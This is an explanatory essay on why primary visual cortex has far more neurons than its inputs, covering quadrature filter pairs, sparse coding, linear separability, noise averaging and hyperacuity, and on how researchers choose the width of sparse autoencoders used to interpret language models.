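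Shiftability does not always require an overcomplete code. The standard set of sine and cosine waves is complete but not overcomplete, and the responses to the sine and cosine at each frequency together give the response to that wave at any position. But each wave covers the whole image, so the response to it doesn't show where anything is. A code whose features are both local and shiftable needs extra elements.

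### Amplitude and phase

A sine and a cosine are the same wave a quarter of a cycle apart, and a pair of local filters can have the same relationship. Suppose each filter has stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, and the image is a grating with the same stripes. If $\theta$ is the grating's position within its cycle and $A$ is its contrast, the two responses are $A\cos\theta$ and $A\sin\theta$. For a contrast of 1, moving the grating one pixel at a time gives:

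| Shift in pixels | First filter | Second filter | Amplitude | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0° |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 45° |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 90° |
| 3 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 135° |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 180° |

The amplitude is the square root of the sum of the squared responses. It stays constant because

$$(A\cos\theta)^2 + (A\sin\theta)^2 = A^2.$$

The amplitude is invariant, while the phase is equivariant and increases by 45 degrees per pixel of shift. Together they contain the same information as the two filter responses. But the phase gives the position only within one cycle, since a shift of 8 pixels leaves the grating looking the same.

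Adelson and Bergen (1985), in *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, used this arithmetic to explain complex cells. Their filters extend over time as well as space, so each pair responds best to one direction of movement. The sum of the pair's squared outputs, which they call motion energy, is constant for a steadily drifting grating and rises and falls smoothly as an edge passes. It is the same for a light-to-dark edge as for a dark-to-light one. Many complex cells behave like this, although they vary in how much their responses depend on phase.

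The energy model keeps the amplitude and discards the phase. Its response also depends on both speed and contrast, so a weak response can mean either a low-contrast pattern or one moving at a speed the unit doesn't prefer. Adelson and Bergen suggest comparing several units with different preferred speeds, since a change in contrast would scale all their responses together.

Pairing filters increases the number of elements. For the steerable pyramid, Simoncelli and colleagues needed five more filters to supply the quarter-cycle partners of the original four. Nine filters per position give 9 × 4/3, or 12, coefficients per pixel. This is about a twentieth of the macaque's 244 V1 neurons per LGN neuron, so if the code were really 244 times overcomplete, shiftability in position and orientation would explain only a small part of the overcompleteness.

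Invariance can also add neurons without adding features. If each signed response takes two simple cells, the two filters would need four. Adding a complex cell that encodes the amplitude would bring the total to five neurons for two coefficients.

### Learning pairs from films

Olshausen and colleagues asked whether a model could learn such pairs from natural films. This is the second half of the 2009 work that produced the blobs and ridges from still images. Cadieu and Olshausen, in *Learning Transformational Invariants from Natural Movies*, had introduced the model earlier. It builds each frame from complex elements, each of which consists of two real patterns, $\varphi_i^R$ and $\varphi_i^I$:

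$$x(t) = \sum_i \sigma_i(t)\left[\cos\alpha_i(t)\,\varphi_i^R + \sin\alpha_i(t)\,\varphi_i^I\right] + \text{noise}$$

The amplitude $\sigma_i$ controls how strongly the feature appears, and the phase $\alpha_i$ controls how the two patterns mix. If $\hat x(t)$ is the reconstructed frame, the model minimises

$$E = \sum_t |x(t) - \hat x(t)|^2 + \sum_{i,t}\left[\lambda_s\,\sigma_i(t) + \lambda_t\,\big(\sigma_i(t) - \sigma_i(t-1)\big)^2\right].$$

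The $\lambda_s$ term favours few active elements, and the $\lambda_t$ term penalises rapid changes in amplitude. The phase can change freely.

The sparsity term penalizes the amplitude of the pair as a unit, so the penalty for a feature of amplitude 1 stays at 1 as the feature moves through every phase. If the two patterns had separate coefficients, the usual absolute-value penalty for the same feature would be 1 at a phase of 0 degrees but 1.41 at 45 degrees, which would bias the code against the positions in between.

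Olshausen and colleagues trained 400 complex elements on patches of 20 by 20 pixels from nature documentaries. Each element has two patterns, so the dictionary has 800 patterns for 400 pixels. If the filtering left the same share of independent dimensions as in the still images, the overcompleteness ratio would be about 5.

After training, each element was a pair of local, oriented patterns about a quarter of a cycle apart. The model specifies that patterns come in pairs, but the offset between them was learned. The amplitudes were sparse and changed much more slowly than the coefficients of the individual patterns. Steady motion appeared as a steady change of phase while the amplitude was large enough for the phase to be meaningful.

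This made motion easy for a second layer to learn. A pattern moving at one pixel per frame changes the phase by 45 degrees per frame if its stripes repeat every 8 pixels, and by 90 degrees if they repeat every 4. A single number, the speed, therefore sets the rate of change for many elements at once. Cadieu and Olshausen modelled these rates as weighted sums of 100 learned patterns of phase change. Some of the patterns moved the whole patch, while others moved one part of it, stretched it horizontally or warped it. The same one produced similar movement in patches with quite different contents. (Some others had no obvious interpretation.)

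The films may not have been necessary. Chuang, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *A factorization model of V1 complex cells is selectively invariant*, trained a related model without motion cues and still obtained pairs roughly a quarter of a cycle apart, as well as pairs that represent changes other than local movement. The amplitude penalty may therefore explain much of what one might attribute to smoothness over time. However, Lies, Häfner and Bethge (2014), in *Slowness and Sparseness Have Diverging Effects on Complex Cell Learning*, found that rewarding slow change and rewarding sparsity lead to substantially different receptive fields.

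Smoothness may also conflict with variety. Olshausen and colleagues suggest that the blobs and ridges, which the film model never learned, might not give a description of films that changes smoothly. If they don't, smooth change can't be the only thing that shapes features in macaque V1, which has many round receptive fields. Cadieu and Olshausen say that nobody knows whether or how V1 represents phase, and recommend looking for neurons that behave like the phase units in their model.

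### Why a sparse code can jump

Adding elements to a dictionary does not guarantee that the code will change more smoothly as the input changes. For example, copying every element of a wavelet dictionary doubles its size, but the code changes just as abruptly as before.

A dictionary with finely spaced elements can jump too if the code is sparse. Take two elements of length 1 with an inner product of 0.95, which puts them 18.2 degrees apart, and let an input of length 1 turn gradually from the first to the second. Three kinds of code respond very differently:

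| Angle from element 1 | Filter responses | Absolute-value penalty, $\lambda = 0.3$ | Fixed charge of 0.31 per active element |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0.95) | (0.70, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 9.0° | (0.99, 0.99) | (0.36, 0.35) | (0.99, 0) |
| 9.2° | (0.99, 0.99) | (0.35, 0.36) | (0, 0.99) |
| 18.2° | (0.95, 1) | (0, 0.70) | (0, 1) |

Between 9.0 and 9.2 degrees, the input changes by about a third of a percent of its length. The filter responses hardly change, but under the fixed penalty for each active neuron, all the activity moves from one neuron to the other. Using both neurons would remove the remaining error, but that error is far smaller than the penalty for a second active neuron.

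The absolute-value code has no jump, because both elements are active over a range of angles. But within that range, a small change in the input can change the difference between their coefficients by up to $\sqrt{2/(1-c)}$ times as much, where $c$ is the elements' inner product. This factor is 6.3 for an inner product of 0.95 and 20 for 0.995. Adding elements between the existing ones therefore makes this code more sensitive to small changes, unless something else stabilizes it.

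Osindero illustrated the contrast with 11 neighbouring elements and inputs that matched some of them exactly. The filter model gave a graded response across the group, while the sparse code used one element at a time. He admitted that this was an extreme case, but worried that a code that changes discontinuously would make reliable computation difficult in later stages of vision. This seems a fair objection to a count-like penalty, but the table shows that it applies much less to an absolute-value penalty with moderate overlap.

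A model can reduce the jumps, for example, by using the filter responses directly, which gives up much of the sparsity, or by penalising changes over time, as the film model does. If one amplitude drops from 1 to 0 in a single frame while another rises from 0 to 1, the penalty is $2\lambda_t$. Spreading the same exchange evenly over ten frames reduces the penalty to $0.2\lambda_t$, because it depends on the squares of the changes.

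Pooling also helps, but it leaves the jump in the code and mostly removes it from the response passed to later stages. In the last column of the table, the sum of squares is about 0.98 just before and just after the switch. A complex cell that pooled the two neurons would therefore have a nearly invariant response, even though the code beneath it was not smoothly equivariant. The jump would still affect any computation that needed the exact position.

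### Natural videos in macaque V1

*Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories* (Hénaff, Bai and colleagues, 2021) measured how V1 activity in anaesthetised macaques changes from one video frame to the next, recording up to a few dozen neurons at a time. The responses to successive frames form a path, whose curvature is the average angle it turns at each frame. A drifting grating shows why position matters for curvature. In the earlier table, the two filter responses move around a circle, turning by 45 degrees at every step, whereas the phase increases in a straight line.

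For natural videos, the path in V1 was typically straighter than the path of the pixels. The median difference was 9.9 degrees, after allowing for bias in the estimates, but the effect was individually significant in only 23 of 127 cases. For artificial videos that simply faded from the first frame to the last, the path in V1 was more curved than that of the pixels, by a median of 24.4 degrees. Hénaff and colleagues reproduced much of the difference between videos with a model of V1 that filters the image, pools the outputs nonlinearly and normalises them, but they could not do so without the pooling.

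They showed the frames in random order with blanks in between, then put the responses back in order. The straightening therefore can't depend on a mechanism that smooths V1 activity from one frame to the next, as the $\lambda_t$ term does when the film model codes a sequence. Smoothness over time could still have shaped the features during development.

These results count somewhat against wholesale switching in V1. If a different neuron took over completely at every frame, with equally strong responses, the path would turn by 120 degrees each time. In one example recording, the path turned by 19 degrees, compared with 83 for the pixels. Most recordings showed a much smaller reduction, however, and curvature depends on the direction of each step, not its length. Occasional jumps between similar neurons could easily go unnoticed in a sample of a few dozen.

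## What does overcompleteness add in flexibility and precision?

Making responses change smoothly as an image moves would explain only a small part of V1's surplus of neurons. In theory, more neurons could also allow more specialised features, easier classification, less noise and finer judgments of position, though each benefit has limits. Reducing noise and refining position don't require a sparse code, so a high ratio of neurons to inputs is not good evidence of sparse coding.

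### Fewer active neurons, but more to maintain

A dictionary that includes corners can describe a corner with one active element, while a dictionary of edges might need two or three. According to *Constraints on the design of neuromorphic circuits* (2022), sparse activity saves energy and makes different stimuli less likely to activate the same neurons. But specialised neurons are idle most of the time, and idle neurons also use energy.

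Suppose each neuron uses energy $u$ at rest and an extra $s$ when it is active. A population of $m$ neurons with $k$ active then uses

$$mu + ks.$$

The complete dictionary that Olshausen and colleagues trained used 20 of its 100 elements for an average patch. If doubling its size reduced the active elements to 15, the larger dictionary would use less energy only if $5s > 100u$, or $s > 20u$.

At V1's ratio of 244, the same patch would have 24,400 neurons. Even if the number of active neurons fell to zero, the energy saved would be only $20s$. This would offset the upkeep of the other 24,300 neurons only if $s$ were more than about 1,200 times $u$. Because the saving is limited while upkeep grows with every neuron, energy is a much better argument for a modest expansion than for a ratio in the hundreds.

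V1 also has more active neurons than the LGN does. According to *A theory of capacity and sparse neural encoding* (2021), 5 to 10% of V1 neurons respond to any one natural scene. At 244 V1 neurons per LGN neuron, 12 to 24 V1 neurons are active for every LGN neuron, active or not. V1 would have fewer active neurons than the LGN has neurons only if less than 0.4% of V1 were active. (This comparison ignores firing rates, which also affect energy use.) Saving energy could therefore explain why a V1 of this size is sparsely active, but not why V1 is this large. According to the same paper, the usual arguments for sparse activity do not necessarily justify expansion.

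### Classes that a weighted sum can separate

A larger code may also put the information in an image into a form that later neurons can use more easily. In the lecture *Sensory Representations in Deep Networks*, Sompolinsky tests the form of a code by how well a linear classifier can use it. A linear classifier takes a weighted sum of the neurons' activities and assigns the image to one of two classes depending on whether the sum is above a threshold.

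A linear expansion is no help to such a classifier. If the expanded code is $z = Mx$, a classifier with weights $w$ computes

$$w \cdot z = w \cdot (Mx) = (M^{\mathsf T}w)\cdot x,$$

which is just a weighted sum of the original inputs. A classifier that read the inputs directly with weights $M^{\mathsf T}w$ would give the same answers.

The three arrows in the plane show how a nonlinear code can help. Suppose a classifier with a threshold of zero has to give a positive sum for $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_3$ and a negative one for $\varphi_2$. Since $\varphi_2 = \varphi_1 + \varphi_3$, any weighted sum that is positive for $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_3$ is also positive for $\varphi_2$. The least-squares code has the same problem because it is linear. But the absolute-value rule gives the codes $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, which a classifier with weights 1, −1 and 1 separates correctly.

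In 1965, Thomas Cover counted how many ways of dividing $P$ points into two classes a linear classifier with a threshold of zero can achieve in $N$ dimensions:

$$C(P,N) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}$$

The formula requires the points to be in general position, meaning that no $N$ or fewer are linearly dependent. It comes from adding the points one at a time. Each achievable division of the $P$ old points extends to the new point in at least one way, and in both ways if a plane that makes the division can pass through the new point. There are $C(P,N-1)$ divisions that extend in both ways, so $C(P+1,N) = C(P,N) + C(P,N-1)$. Repeating this step gives the formula.

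For three points in two dimensions, the count is 6 of the 8 possible divisions. The two failures are the division in the arrow example and the same division with the classes swapped. With 20 points, the chance that a randomly chosen division is achievable rises quickly with the number of dimensions:

| Dimensions | Achievable divisions of 20 points |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 15 | 99% |
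| 20 | 100% |

A linear expansion from 5 to 20 neurons would stay at 1%, because only a nonlinear one can add dimensions.

The nonlinearity can be very simple. *Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations* (2020) studies codes that multiply the input by a large random matrix and keep only the $k$ largest results. Weighted sums of such a code can approximate smooth functions of the input, given enough neurons, and the number needed depends on the input's dimension and the function's smoothness. *Optimal rates for density and mode estimation with expand-and-sparsify representations* (2026) lists the cat's visual cortex, the rodent olfactory system and the electric sense of some fish among the systems with this general pattern of expansion and sparse activity.

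### Random expansion amplifies noise

Cover's count treats every image as an exact point. In practice, the same object gives a slightly different input each time, and a classifier has to put them all in the same class. Babadi and Sompolinsky (2014), in *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations*, modelled this with clusters of inputs, each scattered around a template. They found that expansion through random weights amplifies the scatter, and that sparser codes amplify it more.

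The effect is easiest to calculate when half of the expanded neurons are active. If each input neuron is either +1 or −1, flipping 10% of them gives a noise level of 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no noise and 1 means that the input is unrelated to its template. The noisy input has a correlation of 0.8 with the template, so the two are 37 degrees apart. Each expanded neuron fires for inputs on one side of a randomly tilted plane, which passes between the template and the noisy input with probability 37/180, so about 20% of the expanded neurons change state. For unrelated inputs, 50% would change, so the noise level is now about 0.41, twice the original level. In a sparser example that Sompolinsky showed, the noise level rose from 0.2 to 0.6.

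Random expansion moves different templates apart, which helps classification, but it also moves apart inputs that belong together. The expanded templates also overlap more than truly random patterns would. When 100 input neurons feed 1,000 expanded ones, the activity spreads over 1,000 dimensions, but about 100 still have extra variance. With noisy inputs, the classifier's errors therefore fall and then level off as the expanded layer grows.

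Learned weights work better. Babadi and Sompolinsky found that connections reflecting the clusters reduce both the scatter and the excess overlap. In the example above, a neuron whose weights copy a template would have a match of 0.8 with a noisy version of that template and, with 100 inputs, typically about 0.1 with an unrelated pattern. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore keep the neuron active for nearly the whole cluster and silent for nearly everything else. Even with learned weights, though, the errors level off as the layer grows.

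V1's connections from the LGN are not random in this sense, since the inputs to a simple cell line up along an edge. The learned version is probably the better comparison, but natural images don't fall into neat clusters around templates, and the same edge can belong to a face or a fence. So it is hard to say how much V1's expansion helps later areas classify objects, and these models do not predict an expansion ratio for V1.

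### Averaging out noise

Noise that arises within V1 is a simpler reason to have more neurons. Suppose neuron $i$ measures how well the image matches its element, with some noise added: $y_i = \varphi_i \cdot x + \varepsilon_i$. The noise in each neuron is independent and has variance $\sigma^2$. If the elements have length 1 and cover all directions evenly, they form a tight frame, which means that

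$$\sum_i \varphi_i\,(\varphi_i \cdot x) = r\,x$$

for every $x$, where $r = m/n$ is the overcompleteness ratio. We can then recover the input by adding up the elements, weighted by the measurements, and dividing by $r$. The error is $\frac1r\sum_i \varepsilon_i\varphi_i$. Its average squared length is $m\sigma^2/r^2$, so the error per dimension is

$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{m\sigma^2}{r^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{r}.$$

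The three arrows form a tight frame with $r = 3/2$. The error in the first coordinate is $\tfrac23(\varepsilon_1 + \tfrac12\varepsilon_2 - \tfrac12\varepsilon_3)$, which has variance $\tfrac49 \times \tfrac32\,\sigma^2 = \tfrac23\sigma^2$. The error in the second coordinate has the same variance.

Copying existing features produces the same gain as adding new ones. In the plane, four neurons that encode each coordinate twice have an error of $\sigma^2/2$, the same as four neurons with evenly spaced directions. The gain also doesn't require sparse coding, because every neuron signals its match and none suppresses another.

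A sparse code can also reduce noise, depending on whether its inactive neurons are noisy. Its reconstruction adds up the elements without dividing by $r$, so if every coefficient is noisy, the error per dimension is $r\sigma^2$, which grows with the size of the dictionary. If inactive neurons are completely silent and the noise doesn't change which neurons are active, only the $k$ active ones add noise, and the error per dimension is $k\sigma^2/n$. With 7 active elements in 100 dimensions, this is $0.07\sigma^2$.

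Doi, Balcan and Lewicki, in *A Theoretical Analysis of Robust Coding over Noisy Overcomplete Channels*, worked out the best linear code when every neuron has the same limited signal-to-noise ratio $\gamma^2$. They imposed no sparsity. For signals of one dimension, or of two with equal variance, the smallest possible error as a share of the signal's variance is

$$\frac{1}{r\gamma^2 + 1}.$$

More neurons can therefore make up for less reliable ones. With 1 bit of capacity per neuron, $\gamma^2$ is 3, and an eightfold expansion should reduce the error by a factor of 25/4, or 6.25. In a test on 8-by-8-pixel image blocks, going from 64 neurons to 512 reduced the error from 3.8% to 0.6%, a factor of 6.3.

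ICA and wavelet codes with the same noise had errors of about a third. Most of the improvement over them therefore came from allowing the neurons' signals to be correlated, before any expansion. The journal version, *Robust Coding Over Noisy Overcomplete Channels* (2007), reports that the method also beat principal component analysis.

When the signal varies more in some directions than in others, adding neurons can change what the population represents. In one of these examples, the input had a variance of 1.87 along one axis and 0.13 along the other, and $\gamma^2$ was 1. With two neurons, the best code used both for the first axis and ignored the second. With three or more, the neurons spread out to represent both axes. So noise reduction does not always produce copies, and finding that V1 neurons differ would not rule out noise reduction.

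The calculation depends on the noise being independent. If $M$ neurons carry copies of a signal and the noise in every pair has correlation $c$, averaging them leaves a noise variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{M}\right).$$

With a noise correlation of 0.1 between neurons, averaging 244 neurons reduces the variance only to $0.104\,\sigma^2$, and no number of neurons can reduce it below $0.1\,\sigma^2$. If the noise were independent, the variance would fall to $0.004\,\sigma^2$. Some shared noise is unavoidable, because V1 neurons that receive input from the same LGN neuron all receive the noise in its signal.

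Shared noise limits the gain only when it resembles a change in the image. If the same noise $\varepsilon$ affects all three arrow neurons, the reconstruction error is $\tfrac23\varepsilon(\varphi_1+\varphi_2+\varphi_3)$, which has length $\tfrac43|\varepsilon|$. If neuron 2 preferred the opposite direction, the elements would add up to zero and the shared noise would cancel. In the mouse recordings described earlier, information about small changes in tilt was still growing at about 20,000 neurons, so most of the shared noise there may have been harmless.

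### Position finer than the receptor spacing

People can judge the position of a line or edge to within a fraction of the distance between neighbouring cones in the fovea, an ability called hyperacuity. Horace Barlow suggested an explanation that also gives a role to the many small cells in layer 4C, V1's input layer. In his account, the LGN sends V1 samples of the image, and these cells fill in the values between the samples on a finer grid. He wrote on the problem in *Reconstructing the visual image in space and time* (1979) and developed the idea in his published lecture of 1981.

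Crick, Marr and Poggio (1980), in *An Information Processing Approach to Understanding the Visual Cortex*, connected hyperacuity with a theory of how vision finds edges. If a filter with a centre and an opposing surround moves across an edge, its output goes from negative to positive and passes through zero at the edge. Suppose two neighbouring samples of this output are −0.3 and 0.7. A straight line between them crosses zero three tenths of the way along, so the edge's position is known to much better than the spacing of the samples. This works because the blur in the eye and the filter itself make the output vary smoothly. A grid cell at that point could compute the value from the two samples:

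$$0.7 \times (-0.3) + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0$$

In *Marr's Approach to Vision*, Poggio (1981) describes the proposal as one of several possibilities. The small cells of layer 4C would reconstruct the filtered image in this way, with the help of inhibition within the cortex, and simple cells would detect zero-crossings in the result.

The cell counts fit reasonably well. Westover and Anderson (2003), in *Layer 4C in monkey V1 may linearize the output of the LGN*, cite estimates that each LGN fibre connects to 30 to 100 cells in layer 4C. If those cells formed a square grid around each LGN position, the spacing would be 5 to 10 times finer in each direction. This grid is overcomplete because it has more distinct receptive fields than input dimensions. But it is a linear code, and most cells would be active whenever the image had any contrast.

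Hyperacuity does not require a grid, because the two samples already determine where the edge is, and a later neuron could use them directly. *Visual Hyperacuity* shows that a program can compute positions this precisely from zero-crossings or from the centre of a light distribution. Poggio, Fahle and Edelman found in *Synthesis of Visual Modules from Examples* that networks can learn hyperacuity tasks from a few examples. In *Models of Perceptual Learning in Vernier Hyperacuity*, Weiss and colleagues extended this kind of model to account for how people's hyperacuity changes with practice, which a fixed grid alone does not explain.

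A finer grid also can't remove noise in the samples. If each sample in the example has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimated edge position is typically off by about 0.08 of the sample spacing. Adding grid cells would not reduce this error, because they would all use the same two noisy samples. A finer grid could still help if it makes position easier for later neurons to read, or if the cells add their own noise, which later neurons could reduce by averaging over more cells.

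Westover and Anderson report that later experiments failed to confirm the proposal's key predictions. They also note that layer 4C cells seem simply to inherit the receptive fields of the LGN neurons that drive them, whereas interpolating cells should have fields centred between those of their inputs. Small differences in position would be easy to miss, though, so this objection is not decisive.

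Work on the cat supports a version of this idea one stage earlier, in the LGN. Martinez, Molano-Mazon and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Wiring of Thalamic Receptive Fields Optimizes Spatial Sampling*, point out that the cat's LGN has more relay cells than the retina has ganglion cells, and that relay cells often combine several retinal inputs. In their model, the LGN resamples the image, which could make a stimulus's position easier to detect when the input is noisy. Resampling also blurs edges, but the arrangement of excitation and inhibition in the receptive fields seems to offset some of the blur.

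Westover and Anderson suggest that the extra cells in layer 4C correct a distortion in the LGN's response to contrast, rather than help represent position. LGN responses level off at high contrast, yet simple cells respond almost linearly to the image. Suppose the layer 4C cells driven by one LGN neuron have different thresholds. As contrast rises, more of them become active, so their weighted sum can keep growing even as the LGN response flattens. In their example, 30 ON cells and 30 OFF cells were enough to undo the distortion. In simulations, this preserved more information about the image, as long as the extra step added little noise. The explanation predicts that layer 4C cells with the same receptive field should have different response curves, but in 2003 nobody had the data to test this. If it is right, V1 could have dozens of neurons per LGN neuron without representing any new spatial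 features.

### What to look for in V1

The best way to tell sparse coding from noise reduction and interpolation is to look for competition between neurons with overlapping features. In the three-arrow example, we can compare neuron 1's responses to its own preferred pattern at half contrast, $\tfrac12\varphi_1$, and to its neighbour's pattern at full contrast, $\varphi_2$. Both stimuli have an inner product of 0.5 with neuron 1's element, so a neuron whose response depends only on this inner product responds equally to both.

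| How neuron 1 responds | Own pattern, half contrast | Neighbour's pattern, full contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Reports its match | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reports its match if above 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Divides its match by 1 plus the summed squares of all matches | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Sparse code with a very small penalty | 0.50 | 0 |

Only the sparse code silences neuron 1 for its neighbour's pattern while leaving it fully responsive to its own. A threshold can also silence the neuron, but it does so for both patterns. Divisive normalisation weakens the response to the neighbour's pattern but does not eliminate it. In real recordings, noise could make a weak response look like silence, so experimenters would need many repetitions and neurons whose overlap they had measured.

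This test can't distinguish copies from interpolating cells because both would respond according to their match. A precise map of layer 4C could distinguish them, since the receptive fields of copies should cluster at the positions of the LGN inputs, while those of interpolating cells should fill the gaps between these positions.

V1 could also use sparse coding and still gain from averaging or interpolation. Olshausen and colleagues point out that most image features fall between dictionary elements, so a sparse code often has to combine neighbouring elements to represent intermediate positions. Noise may even cause sparseness. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (2023), Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct small photographs with random noise added. The networks' units became sparsely active and specialised, with receptive fields like those in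 the brain, although the training did not explicitly reward sparseness. Sparse activity and specialised receptive fields in V1 are therefore compatible with a circuit that developed mainly to cope with noise.

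## How wide should a sparse autoencoder be, and does V1 offer guidance?

Researchers can give a sparse autoencoder as many units as they have the resources to train, and recent ones range from one unit per input dimension to more than a thousand. Wider autoencoders reconstruct their input more accurately and find rarer features, but they also split single features into several, and no known width gives a definitive list of features. V1's neuron ratio offers little help in choosing a width, because the two ratios compare different things and have different limits.

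### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Individual neurons are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

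Their explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations. The directions overlap slightly, but this causes little interference if few features are active at once. A space of 512 dimensions has room for many such directions. Two random ones typically have an inner product of about 0.04, and even the closest pair among 131,072 would have an inner product of only about 0.3.

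If the hypothesis is right, each list of activations is a sparse weighted sum of elements from an overcomplete dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) treats finding that dictionary as equivalent to Olshausen and Field's problem, with activations in place of pixels. A sparse autoencoder solves it approximately, in two steps:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat x = W_d f + b_d$$

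The encoder turns the activations $x$ into coefficients $f$, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder adds up the dictionary elements, which are the columns of $W_d$, weighted by $f$. Training adjusts both to minimise the squared error plus the usual absolute-value penalty on $f$, and keeps the elements at length 1.

The encoder has no competition between units, so it can't do everything that sparse coding does. In the earlier two-pixel example, $\varphi_2 = 0.6\varphi_1 + 0.8\varphi_3$. For unit 2 to stay silent for $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_3$ at every contrast, neither its bias nor its weighted input from either pattern can be positive. Its weighted input from $\varphi_2$ then can't be positive either, so it never responds to its own pattern. With a high threshold, the unit can respond only to $\varphi_2$ at full contrast, but it then fails to respond when $\varphi_2$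 is faint.

Bricken and colleagues accepted this limitation on purpose. They worried that an iterative method might recover features that the network can't use, because the network's layers also work in a single step. The one-step encoder also needs little enough compute to train on billions of examples.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, restored some competition with a rule called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 1$, it selects the right unit for each of the three patterns at any contrast. However, TopK makes all units compete, whether or not their features overlap.

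### Sweeps, budgets and dead units

The expansion factor is the number of hidden units divided by the width of the activations. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 hidden units on a layer of 512 neurons, so their expansion factors ranged from 1 to 256. They did most of their detailed analysis at a factor of 8.

The simplest way to choose a factor is to train several widths and compare them. *Med-SegLens* (2026) did this for a network that segments medical images. It used a factor of 16, because 8 gave broad features and 32 gave fragmented features and many dead units (units that never activate).

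*ELROND* (2026), which studies image generators, chose a factor of 1 after a similar sweep. At that width, 1,497 of 2,048 units were ever active (73%), compared with 9,228 of 65,536 (14%) at a factor of 32. But the number of active units rose sixfold, so the wider dictionaries learned more directions. The widest one also had more units than the 50,000 examples it was trained on. A factor of 1 may be the most efficient choice here, but it is not an estimate of the number of features.

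For large language models, the main constraint is the amount of computation available. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million units on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Training computation is proportional to the number of units times the number of training steps, so they measured which combination gave the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. As that amount grew, the best number of units rose somewhat faster than the best number of steps.

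The share of dead units rose from 2% to 35% to 65% as width increased, so a 32-fold increase in width gave only about 11 times as many live units. Anthropic has not published the width of the model's activations, so the expansion factors are unknown. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, assumes a width of about 12,000 and guesses factors of 83, 333 and 2,833. Counting only live units would reduce the last figure to just under 1,000.

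Dead units are partly a result of the training method, though. Up to 90% of units were dead when Gao and colleagues took no countermeasures. They then initialized each unit's encoder weights to its dictionary element and added a loss term that trains dead units to reconstruct the remaining error. With these changes, only 7% of units were dead in a 16-million-unit autoencoder trained on GPT-4 activations.

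They also fitted a formula for the error of an autoencoder with $n$ units, $k$ of them active. For GPT-4 it is

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-0.017-0.042\ln k} + e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}.$$

The first term shrinks as the autoencoder gets wider, while the second is a floor that no width can remove. Putting in some numbers gives the error as a share of the variance of the activations:

| Units | Error with 32 active | Error with 128 active |
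|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The error falls smoothly, without a kink that would show where the features run out. The floor could come from noise in the activations or from structure that a sparse sum doesn't fit. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out that the formula comes from a single layer, so the slope and the floor could well differ elsewhere.

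The computing needed for training also grows faster than width. For autoencoders trained on GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of units, so an autoencoder ten times as wide needs about 4.5 times as many tokens and 45 times as much computing. Autoencoders for larger language models also needed more units to reach the same error.

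A more direct approach is to choose the width based on which concepts the autoencoder should find. *Scaling Monosemanticity* tested 100 to 200 words in each of four categories, such as chemical elements and cities. An autoencoder was more likely than not to have a unit for a concept if the concept's frequency in the text was at least slightly below one divided by the number of live units. Finding a unit for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore take about a billion live units. Even the widest autoencoder had units for only about 60% of London's boroughs, though the language model could name all of them.

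### Widths in recent releases

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released autoencoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 language models, which have from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For the main activations that pass from layer to layer, they offer the same four widths for every model. These activations have 640 numbers in the smallest model and 5,376 in the largest, so the expansion factors are very different:

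| Units | Factor for the smallest model | Factor for the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 26 | 3 |
| 65,536 | 102 | 12 |
| 262,144 | 410 | 49 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,638 | 195 |

*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends 262,144 units for most people who want to find features connected to a model's behaviour, and adds that the two smaller widths may also be useful. This advice is the same for every model size, so the expansion factor varies with the size of the model.

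Work on image networks uses much lower factors. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tests 4, 8 and 16 on DINOv2, a network that analyses photographs. With such a wide spread, current practice does not seem to be converging on a number. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, treats the width as a setting the researcher picks, distinct from the unknown number of features in the network.

### What the extra units do

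In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight autoencoders on the 768-dimensional activations of GPT-2 small, an early language model. Each autoencoder averaged between 35 and 44 active units per token.

| Units | Expansion factor | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 2 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 8 | 1.63 |
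| 12,288 | 16 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 32 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 64 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 128 | 1.14 |

The first doubling removed 0.50 of the error, and the last removed only 0.07. About 70% of the total improvement had been reached at a factor of 8.

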